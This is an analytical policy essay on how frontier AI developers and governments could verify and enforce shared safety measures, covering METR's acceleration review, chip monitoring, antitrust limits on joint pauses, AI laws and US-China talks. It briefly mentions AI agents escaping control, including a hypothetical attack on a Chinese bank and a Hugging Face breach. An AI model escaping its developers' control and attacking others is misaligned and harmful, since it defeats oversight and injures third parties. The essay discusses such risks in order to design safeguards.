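METR's review of Anthropic's data is the best example so far of what deep access can achieve. The review began before Anthropic promised to embed evaluators and was separate from that program. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup came from using AI in research. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

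METR's main measurement compared how fast Anthropic's scores on a version of Epoch AI's capability index grew before and after October 2025. Growth was 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

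METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other reasons for caution. For example, the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

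Outsiders who tested every public model would have noticed at most part of this acceleration, and those who only counted chips would have missed it. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the result relies partly on three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. METR was also confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

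But a pacing agreement would need better measurements than this. If developers had agreed to improve their models at no more than 1.5 times the old rate, METR's main estimate would suggest that Anthropic had exceeded the limit, but the estimate's confidence interval starts at exactly 1.5. Anthropic could also point to the alternative analyses, some of which put its rate well under the limit. An agreement to delay a named training run, or to keep a new model out of research for a fixed number of days, would be much easier to check from inside.

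The public can't check METR's work either. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and according to the published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could list which important items it was and wasn't able to discuss, so readers know roughly what was left out but have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

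### Watching the chips

Monitoring computing clusters covers developers that never invited an evaluator, including those in other countries. Inspectors can already use satellite images, power consumption data, chip sales records and visits to data centers. These methods work best for finding large undeclared sites. They are much less effective at detecting forbidden work on declared chips, because a developer can switch chips from serving customers to training models without visibly changing the building.

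Random checks would help. If a forbidden run used 1% of a developer's declared chips, 23 random checks would have about a 21% chance of landing on at least one of those chips, which is just over the threshold in the $2 billion example. With 230 checks, the chance would be 90%. But inspectors must be able to tell what a chip has been used for, and the developer controls the records.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way around this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of the data and settings it used for training. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the training and check whether the results matched the snapshots. To hide a run, a developer would need to invent a training history that passed this test.

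Most of the stronger verification methods need hardware that is not yet in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for work on thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Governments could start on the three that rely on people with little new technology. Many of the technical parts have not yet been built, or have not been tested against a determined attempt to defeat them. Chips already in data centers are also a problem for built-in features, because a developer that replaced a quarter of its original chips each year would still have half of them after two years. Attached devices could cover the older chips sooner.

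Cluster monitoring also gives outsiders little information about how a developer protects its weights or what it does with a finished model. Better training methods can make monitoring even less effective. If the number of chips needed to produce a dangerous capability halves each year, a training run that needed 100,000 chips would need only 12,500 three years later, and more developers could hide it.

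### Employees who speak up

Employees can see things that satellites and short visits miss, and a whistleblower program costs little to run. If 50 employees know about an omission and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 39%. A company can lower that chance by telling fewer people. If only five employees know, it falls to 5%, but if legal protection and a trusted place to report raised each person's chance of reporting to 5%, the overall chance would rise to 23%.

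Employees can lose a lot by reporting violations. Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped this policy after the news site Vox exposed it. California has since prohibited frontier developers from retaliating against employees in certain safety roles who report catastrophic risks. This protection may not cover many others who might notice a violation, such as an engineer who sees a forbidden training run on the cluster.

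Inspectors with access to the developer have to check a whistleblower's report, because the employee may have misunderstood the decision or have a grudge against a manager. Automation could also make reports rarer, since very few people would need to know about a secret project if AI agents did most of the work. METR learned that people assisted by AI still do most of the research at Anthropic, but it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

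### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Companies reasonably worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, since an evaluator may work at several laboratories in turn. The security of model weights also matters to everyone else, because if inspections led to a theft, it would do more harm than many of the omissions they were meant to catch.

Some precautions against theft are simple. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, staff accompanied the evaluators, who used company devices that never left the building. Evaluators can also answer most compliance questions without copying the weights, by reading training records, questioning engineers and running tests on the developer's own computers. If 1,000 employees already had comparable access, adding six evaluators under the same controls would increase the number of people who could steal something by 0.6%.

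Letting the public see the evidence is harder. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that an explanation of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. That is a good reason not to publish the details, but it does little to justify withholding them from a second independent evaluator or a government body with strict secrecy rules. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report.

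Inspection between hostile countries is harder still. An American laboratory might let in inspectors from a Californian non-profit, but it would never give Chinese officials company laptops. Agreements between such countries would have to rely much more on the hardware that Baker and colleagues describe, which is meant to confirm compliance without revealing the work.

### Do evaluators depend on the companies they inspect?

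An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be asked to evaluate it again. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models, and it could do little of this work without them. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has a more obvious conflict of interest because Anthropic pays it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter.

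METR's conduct is some evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company and still criticize it publicly. METR published its findings on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and said the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration. But investors may have been pleased that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast. A better test will come when an evaluator finds that a company has broken a promise and that fixing the breach would delay a profitable model.

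Other industries have found ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

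AI developers could pay into a similar fund and let someone else choose the evaluators. Random assignment would be difficult at first because there are so few qualified evaluators, and some of them would need to give up consulting contracts with the companies they inspect. A fund also wouldn't help if a developer refused to admit evaluators, and the developers most likely to omit a safeguard have the least reason to volunteer for an inspection. According to Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, the current arrangements are "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish their commitments.

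## Does the law let developers bind each other, and can it bind those who refuse?

An evaluator can reveal that a developer has broken a promise but can't make the developer keep it. Developers could try to bind each other by contract, though in the United States that may be illegal. Governments could instead bind all developers by statute, including those that never promised anything.

### What antitrust law forbids

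Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law from 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or per se, without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The party suing must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then point to benefits, such as a better product, but they still lose if a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

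A joint pause looks a lot like the kind of agreement that courts condemn outright. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output outright. The Court judged the NCAA's limit by its effects instead, because college football can't exist unless the teams agree on some rules, but still struck it down. AI developers would find it hard to argue that their product requires such agreement, since each can build a model without the others.

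A pause might not survive the rule of reason either. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction.

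A court applying antitrust law's rule of reason looks mainly for benefits to competition and customers. An agreement that makes a product more reliable for customers is fairly easy to defend, but an agreement to refuse help with building weapons mostly benefits people who aren't customers. So the safeguards that developers most need to agree on are probably among the hardest to defend.

### Three agreements

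If three developers share the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities, a court would be very unlikely to condemn the exchange outright, because they haven't agreed to sell less of anything. The court would instead consider the exchange's effects, which include saving each developer from repeating the others' work and warning all of them of dangers. The legal risk rises if the results also reveal when each company plans to release its next model, because competitors that know each other's schedules can slow down together without discussing it. The developers could avoid most of this risk by sending their results to an independent institute that passes on only the warnings.

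A common release standard is riskier. The three might agree, for example, that nobody will sell a model until it refuses 95% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. Courts usually judge product standards by their effects, but they are suspicious when competitors use one to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting with new voters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical safety code. The Supreme Court denied antitrust immunity to Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, even though the company had argued that plastic was a fire hazard.

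The leading AI developers would face a similar accusation if they wrote a standard that only closed models could pass. They might have a good reason, since an open-weight developer can't stop users from removing a model's refusals, but a court would have to distinguish that reason from a wish to get rid of cheap competition. The agreement would be easier to defend if outsiders helped write the standard and each developer remained free to ignore it, though that freedom would also make the standard much less useful against a defector.

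If the three developers instead agreed to postpone their next training runs by six months, they would be limiting output directly. Felstead discusses a more careful scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. If they all sign a contract, a court may condemn it outright. Each could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still stop another's work.

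The features that make a pause trustworthy also make the agreement behind it easy to prove in court. Developers in an assurance game need to convince each other that they will comply, so they would want written commitments, a duty to notify, outside checks and consequences for cheating. A plaintiff would use the same documents to show that they had an agreement.

### Is an exemption necessary?

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already provides some legal protection. It requires courts to judge a joint research venture by its effects, and partners that notify the government don't have to pay triple damages. A joint project to build better monitoring tools could qualify. But the Act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict the partners' other research, so it would do little to protect a joint pause.

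Competitors may also lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The Department of Justice will tell companies in advance whether it plans to challenge an arrangement, but its answer doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

The Defense Production Act goes furthest, letting the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and giving participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. An administration could try using it to coordinate AI developers, but President Trump has rejected a slowdown.

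In September Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

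Amodei and Altman could each be right about a different kind of agreement. OpenAI doesn't need an exemption to start admitting outside evaluators or publishing its safety evidence, because it can do both without anyone else's consent. A shared speed limit would be legally risky. So would the capability limits that Pachocki proposed in November, because developers would be agreeing not to train models beyond a certain level.

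Better guidance would reduce the uncertainty. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a joint inquiry into replacing them. Felstead wants new guidelines to explain when the agencies would judge a pause by its effects. He opposes a general exemption for AI developers because the industry is already concentrated and companies could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion.

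### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Grok's developer, also called xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's first essay within hours, the companies agreed to slow down, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

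The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous, in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption, according to Fortune.

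The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), companies can usually get such a case dismissed unless something besides similar behavior suggests that they coordinated. Four industry leaders who praise the same idea in public have not clearly promised each other anything. In September they had no common speed, start date or penalty, and Anthropic's later delay didn't depend on what its rivals did.

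But developers' own statements give the plaintiffs one argument. The complaint cites the employees' July letter, which described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. When a company does something that would be against its interest unless its rivals did the same, courts sometimes treat that as a sign of an agreement. Developers have repeatedly said in public that slowing down is this kind of conduct.

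Encouragement from officials probably wouldn't protect developers. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that said the government had known about and gone along with their scheme to support prices. The White House accord has no legal force, so citing it to justify a joint delay might not help developers either.

Such a suit could deter cooperation even if the damages were small. Suppose 20 million subscribers paid $20 a month and proved that a slowdown had made their subscriptions worth 5% less for six months. Their loss would be $120 million, which antitrust law triples to $360 million, and any one defendant might have to pay all of it. Anthropic took in about that much every two days in the third quarter of 2026. Felstead is more concerned about years of litigation, further class actions, and suits by state attorneys general.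 A company's lawyers may advise against an agreement even if they expect to defend it successfully in court, because the litigation would take so long.

### What the existing laws require

A statute removes most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. It can also resolve a prisoner's dilemma by making compliance in each company's interest. And it covers companies that reject voluntary agreements. Meta, for example, refused to sign the European Union's code of practice but still has to obey the EU's AI Act.

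The laws differ in how much they require. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly makes a developer's own promises legally binding. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report dangerous incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

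| Law | Whom it covers | Who escapes | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with the strictest duties normally starting at 10^25 training operations | Developers that never offer the model there | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Efficiently trained models, and smaller companies from most duties | $1 million per violation |
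| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers above similar limits | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois has also developed a frontier AI law, SB 315. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) says that a draft bill in the House of Representatives appears to borrow from all three states.

California's approach is weak at protecting collective safeguards because it lets developers set and change their own commitments. A developer may lawfully relax a safeguard if its framework contains a competitor clause. It may also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. In February, Anthropic could therefore withdraw its pledge to pause without breaking the law. A developer that wants to avoid fines might also promise less from the start. But California does prohibit developers from secretly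 breaking clear commitments in their published frameworks, which is an improvement on a voluntary promise.

The fines in the two states are very small. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1 million in about eight minutes. If omitting a safeguard were worth $2 billion, as in the earlier example, a fine of that size wouldn't deter a company even if detection were certain, though the company might still comply to avoid bad publicity. The EU's maximum fine is much larger. Four quarters like Anthropic's third would bring in $68 billion, and 3% of that is just over $2 billion. Even then, the chance of detection would have to be about 98% for the fine alone to deter the omission.

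The limits based on training operations can also miss capable models. A common estimate of the number is six times the model's active parameters times the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, which gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

That is a third of the EU's limit and a thirtieth of California's, although V3 was competitive with leading American models of the time on many tests. The European Commission can extend the strictest duties to a model below the EU's limit. California's lawmakers would have to change the law to do the same, and even then a developer that trains this efficiently might have too little revenue for most of the duties to apply.

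### The bills in Congress

Congress hasn't passed a general law on frontier AI. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the 269-page draft that Hendrix describes. It would have applied to frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million and, for three years, overridden state laws specifically about model development. In July they introduced the Frontier Act. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the act would require audits and create an official in the Department of Commerce to license the auditors. The secretary of commerce could suspend a company's AI development, and the company would risk civil or criminal penalties if it disobeyed.

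Narrower bills followed. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers maintain a way to shut down their advanced systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two representatives announced after the Hugging Face breach, would have a government standards agency work out how organizations can identify and control AI agents. Neither would stop a developer from training a more capable model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules.

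Anthropic circulated a draft bill of its own in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relying on a Politico report, says the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of very serious harm. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other part of the government could suspend a model. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

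| Proposal | When the government could stop a model | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act (July) | The company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The secretary of commerce |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | A federal judge, at the Department of Commerce's request |
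| Amodei's second essay (November) | The model is too capable for its safeguards, even without an imminent risk | A qualified government agency |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Always for superintelligence, and for other advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules | Congress, in the law itself |

The word "imminent" makes a big difference. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion in damage, so it alone would not have met the test in Anthropic's draft. A court might also struggle to call the risk from a half-finished training run imminent. Yet a safeguard such as pacing has to start before a model is dangerous, because a developer that waits for proof of danger may already have a model that thieves can steal or that can act on its own.

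Anthropic's draft would also override certain state laws, including some in California. The company had written in June that states should keep their full powers without a strong federal law. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for "surgical" limits on state law that would leave states free to regulate subjects such as child safety.

Whether federal law is a floor or a ceiling matters for the least careful developer. Suppose California requires a safeguard that stops 90% of attacks, other states require nothing, and a new federal law requires 70%. If the federal law is a floor, every American developer must reach at least 70%, and those covered by California's law must still reach 90%. If it is a ceiling, no state can require more than 70%.

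### Amodei's case for legislation

Amodei's proposals in his 30 November essay go much further than the October draft. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he welcomed voluntary agreements such as the White House accord but argued that one company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public. This is a weakest-link argument for compulsory safeguards that fits persistent misuse and irreversible accidents well, but other harms less well.

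He wants companies to assess the risks of a frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it. Government agencies, or private organizations they license, would test the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control, and would also try to break the protections around the weights. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.

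The government could then stop a company from training, using or releasing a model, after following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the combination as close to a license to train and thinks it is the essay's most far-reaching idea. Altman and Brockman also called for shared limits in an essay the same day, but Parekh notes that they gave the government no role.

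In September Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities. He now prefers thresholds, under which an agency such as CAISI would block a model that was too capable for its safeguards. A limit on computing power slows a careful developer as much as a careless one, whereas a threshold lets a company go faster if it makes its models safer. A threshold requires someone to measure capability and safety well.

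His proposed speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, probably with exceptions for safety work. The agency could lengthen the wait. As with Anthropic's 14-day rule, a company would lose less time than the full waiting period. A 90-day wait would set the company back 15 days if the new model made research 20% faster, and 60 days if it tripled the speed.

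The rule also limits how often AI can speed up its own development. With a 90-day wait, at most about four generations of models a year could contribute to their successors. One reason to apply the rule to every developer is that Anthropic's own 14-day rule has no effect on its competitors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that the day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress.

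Amodei would leave companies liable for the harm they cause even if they followed the rules. Otherwise a company might stop improving its safeguards once it had met the legal minimum.

### Too weak, too strong, or insincere

Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he objects that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic partly supports him. If each new generation made research 50% faster, four generations would make it about five times as fast within a year. With a 60-day wait, there could be six generations, making it about eleven times as fast. These are upper limits, because training takes time too. They also leave out the agency's power to block a model, which could stop the process altogether.

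Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that the agency would know when to use it. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so judging models case by case could give companies official approval for dangerous work. They seem right about today's tests, and this is a serious problem for any rule based on thresholds. Sanders and Casar's permanent ban faces a similar problem, since an official would have to recognize that a system was about to become superintelligent. A temporary pause on all advanced development avoids this problem, but it would also stop models that would have been harmless.

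Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. In October he called the company's draft bill pretty reasonable and more than other frontier labs had done, though weaker than the Frontier Act. By the end of November he was much harsher, pointing out that this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it contained little of what Amodei's essay recommended. Amodei has promised to make legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes testing that promise by writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

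Conservative critics worry that the rules would strengthen Anthropic. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the few people qualified to evaluate frontier models mostly belong to a movement close to the company, which would give Anthropic influence over its rivals' auditors. A government that licensed evaluators could reduce this problem by requiring financial independence, a requirement missing from Anthropic's October draft.

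Hot Air also reproduces a more specific complaint, that model legislation from Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations, about 1% of what the largest models now use. A run of that size costs roughly $14 million on rented chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour. Plenty of start-ups could afford that, so the complaint is reasonable if the rules are expensive to follow. But a limit of 10^27 would miss every developer that reached dangerous capabilities with less compute. Lawmakers could require simple tests above a low limit and reserve the expensive duties for models that do badly on them.

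Politics may matter more than any of these arguments. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as moving much more slowly than AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans but could advance when Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January. Trump could still veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him.

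### Where national law stops

A country can enforce its law against a foreign developer that has customers, staff or property there. It has much less power over one that publishes its weights from abroad. Suppose an American court fined Moonshot $1 billion for releasing a model without safeguards, and Moonshot had $10 million in the United States. The court could collect at most $10 million, and anyone who had downloaded the model could keep using it. The government could also forbid American companies to use the model. Most would probably comply, but somebody planning a cyberattack would not.

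A law that applied only to American developers would therefore leave out some of the developers that matter most for misuse. Hot Air reports that Chinese companies released new open-weight flagship models nearly every month in 2026. The newest it lists, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November and ranked 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Epoch AI's October estimate put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind, so a single ranking is weak evidence that the gap has closed. But even with a seven-month gap, American rules on refusals would only delay a determined misuser.

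American businesses also depend on these models, which can be up to 30 times cheaper. A congressional report in November urged the United States to build its own open-weight models. If strict rules made American models more expensive or less useful, some customers would presumably switch to Chinese ones, so the least protected models would gain users.

### What the United States and China are discussing

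The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange was due by November. The Express Tribune reported that China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In a footnote to his second essay, Amodei praised the incident-reporting channel and the encouragement of further cooperation.

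A hotline could be useful after an accident. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the American government, and an early call could prevent retaliation. But a hotline doesn't require any developer to apply a safeguard. An agreement on refusals, the publication of weights or the pace of training would have to bind both sides and include a way to check compliance. The dialogue is at most a place to start negotiating such an agreement.

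Chinese officials appear to share some of the concern. According to Hot Air, China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a self-accelerating trend toward recursive self-improvement. Yet in September, 33 researchers from ByteDance and leading Chinese institutions published a road map for achieving it. In the United States, the companies that warn about recursive self-improvement are also working toward it. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by criticizing "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

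### Should other countries wait for China?

Trump has argued for lighter rules because China could catch up. This argument is strongest against pacing. Amodei estimates that American companies are at most 6 to 12 months ahead. If a 90-day waiting period delayed each new generation by 60 days and there were three generations a year, the Americans would lose 180 days in a year, which is all of a six-month lead, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

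Amodei wants to lengthen American companies' lead over China so that they can use some of that time for safety. He would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centers, protect model weights better, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead allows the leader to take more precautions but doesn't force it to. If there are no binding rules at home, export controls might therefore lengthen American companies' lead without making them more careful.

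Export controls may also make an agreement harder to get. If the Chinese government believes the United States wants to keep it behind, it has less reason to trust an American proposal for a joint slowdown. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook". Supporters of the controls could reply that China will negotiate more seriously if it can't expect to win. Both effects are plausible and could easily occur together.

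Waiting for China makes little sense for several other safeguards. An American law requiring developers to contain their agents would have helped protect Hugging Face whatever Chinese companies did. Better security for weights is even more valuable if a rival country refuses to cooperate, because that country may try to steal them. Rules on refusals would stop some casual misusers immediately and delay the others until an open-weight model caught up.

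Waiting can also prevent the agreement that both sides claim to want. If the United States refuses to regulate until China does, and China takes the same view, neither will start. An American law would at least show Chinese officials what American officials were willing to impose on their own companies. It would also help in negotiations, because a president can't credibly promise that American developers will stop training at a certain level if no American agency has the power to stop them.

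## Which arrangements still work when a developer stays out?

Some developers will probably stay outside any common set of rules for years, so it matters which arrangements protect the public without their cooperation. Treaty negotiators, banks and makers of synthetic DNA have faced this problem, with mixed results.

### Agreements that wait for enough members

A developer may be willing to accept a burdensome safeguard if enough others do, but afraid of being almost the only one. An agreement can remove that fear by taking effect only once a minimum number of developers have joined. Almost all international environmental treaties set such a minimum, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2015).

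Suppose a safeguard costs each of ten developers 4, and each developer that applies it brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten apply it, each gets 10 − 4 = 6. But a developer that applies it pays 4 and gets back only 1 from its own effort. It loses 3 whatever the others do, so nobody applies the safeguard.

Now suppose the developers can sign an agreement that takes effect only when six have joined. If five have already signed, a sixth will sign too, because bringing the agreement into force raises its payoff from 0 to 6 − 4 = 2. A seventh will stay out, because it gets 6 by staying out and 7 − 4 = 3 by joining. The agreement therefore has exactly six members, and the four free riders do better than the members.

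If an agreement among ten developers required at least ten members to take effect, all ten would join, since each would know that its own refusal would end the agreement. McEvoy and colleagues show in theory that players who vote on the minimum number of members will choose an efficient one. But a real developer may refuse for reasons that such a model leaves out, and a single refusal would leave all ten without an agreement.

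The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not taken effect because 44 named countries must all ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States, Russia and China, have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had less demanding ratification requirements and took effect in 2005, but without the United States.

For a weakest-link safeguard, the minimum membership has to include every capable developer, so any of them can veto the agreement. That is still better than an agreement that burdens nine developers while the tenth makes their effort useless. This design suits pacing better. Five leading developers could agree to slow down once all five had signed, even if a holdout several months behind refused, as long as the slowdown was shorter than the holdout's lag. Anthropic's conditions for a joint pause were a rough version of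 this, but they didn't specify which laboratories had to take part, so no rival could tell whether its signature would be decisive.

The clause also does nothing about compliance. A secret defector can sign, help the agreement reach its minimum, and then skip the safeguard.

### Clubs that make staying out expensive

The economist William Nordhaus blames the Kyoto Protocol's failure on free riding. IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014) describes a lecture in which he said that countries dropped out one by one when cutting emissions became costly, and that there were no penalties for leaving. He proposed a climate club, whose members would cut emissions and put a tariff on imports from non-members. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) used an economic model and found that without sanctions, the only stable coalitions did very little. Small trade penalties were enough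 to sustain a large coalition.

Suppose that, in the example with ten developers, each member penalizes every non-member by withholding something worth 1, such as business or technical help. If there are k members, a non-member gains k from the members' safeguards but loses k to the penalties, which leaves it with 0. If it joined, it would get k + 1 − 4 = k − 3.

| Developers already in | Staying out, no penalty | Staying out, with penalty | Joining |
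|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 |

Once four developers have joined, each of the others does best by joining too, so the club grows to include all ten. The hard part is getting the first four to join. Requiring five members before the club's rules take effect would solve this, because nobody would have to meet its obligations until membership was worthwhile.

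The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used both methods. To take effect, it needed at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. Members then had to stop trading the chemicals with non-members, and the treaty restricted trade in products containing them, such as refrigerators. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. The trade restrictions weren't the only reason, because manufacturers were developing substitutes and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change.

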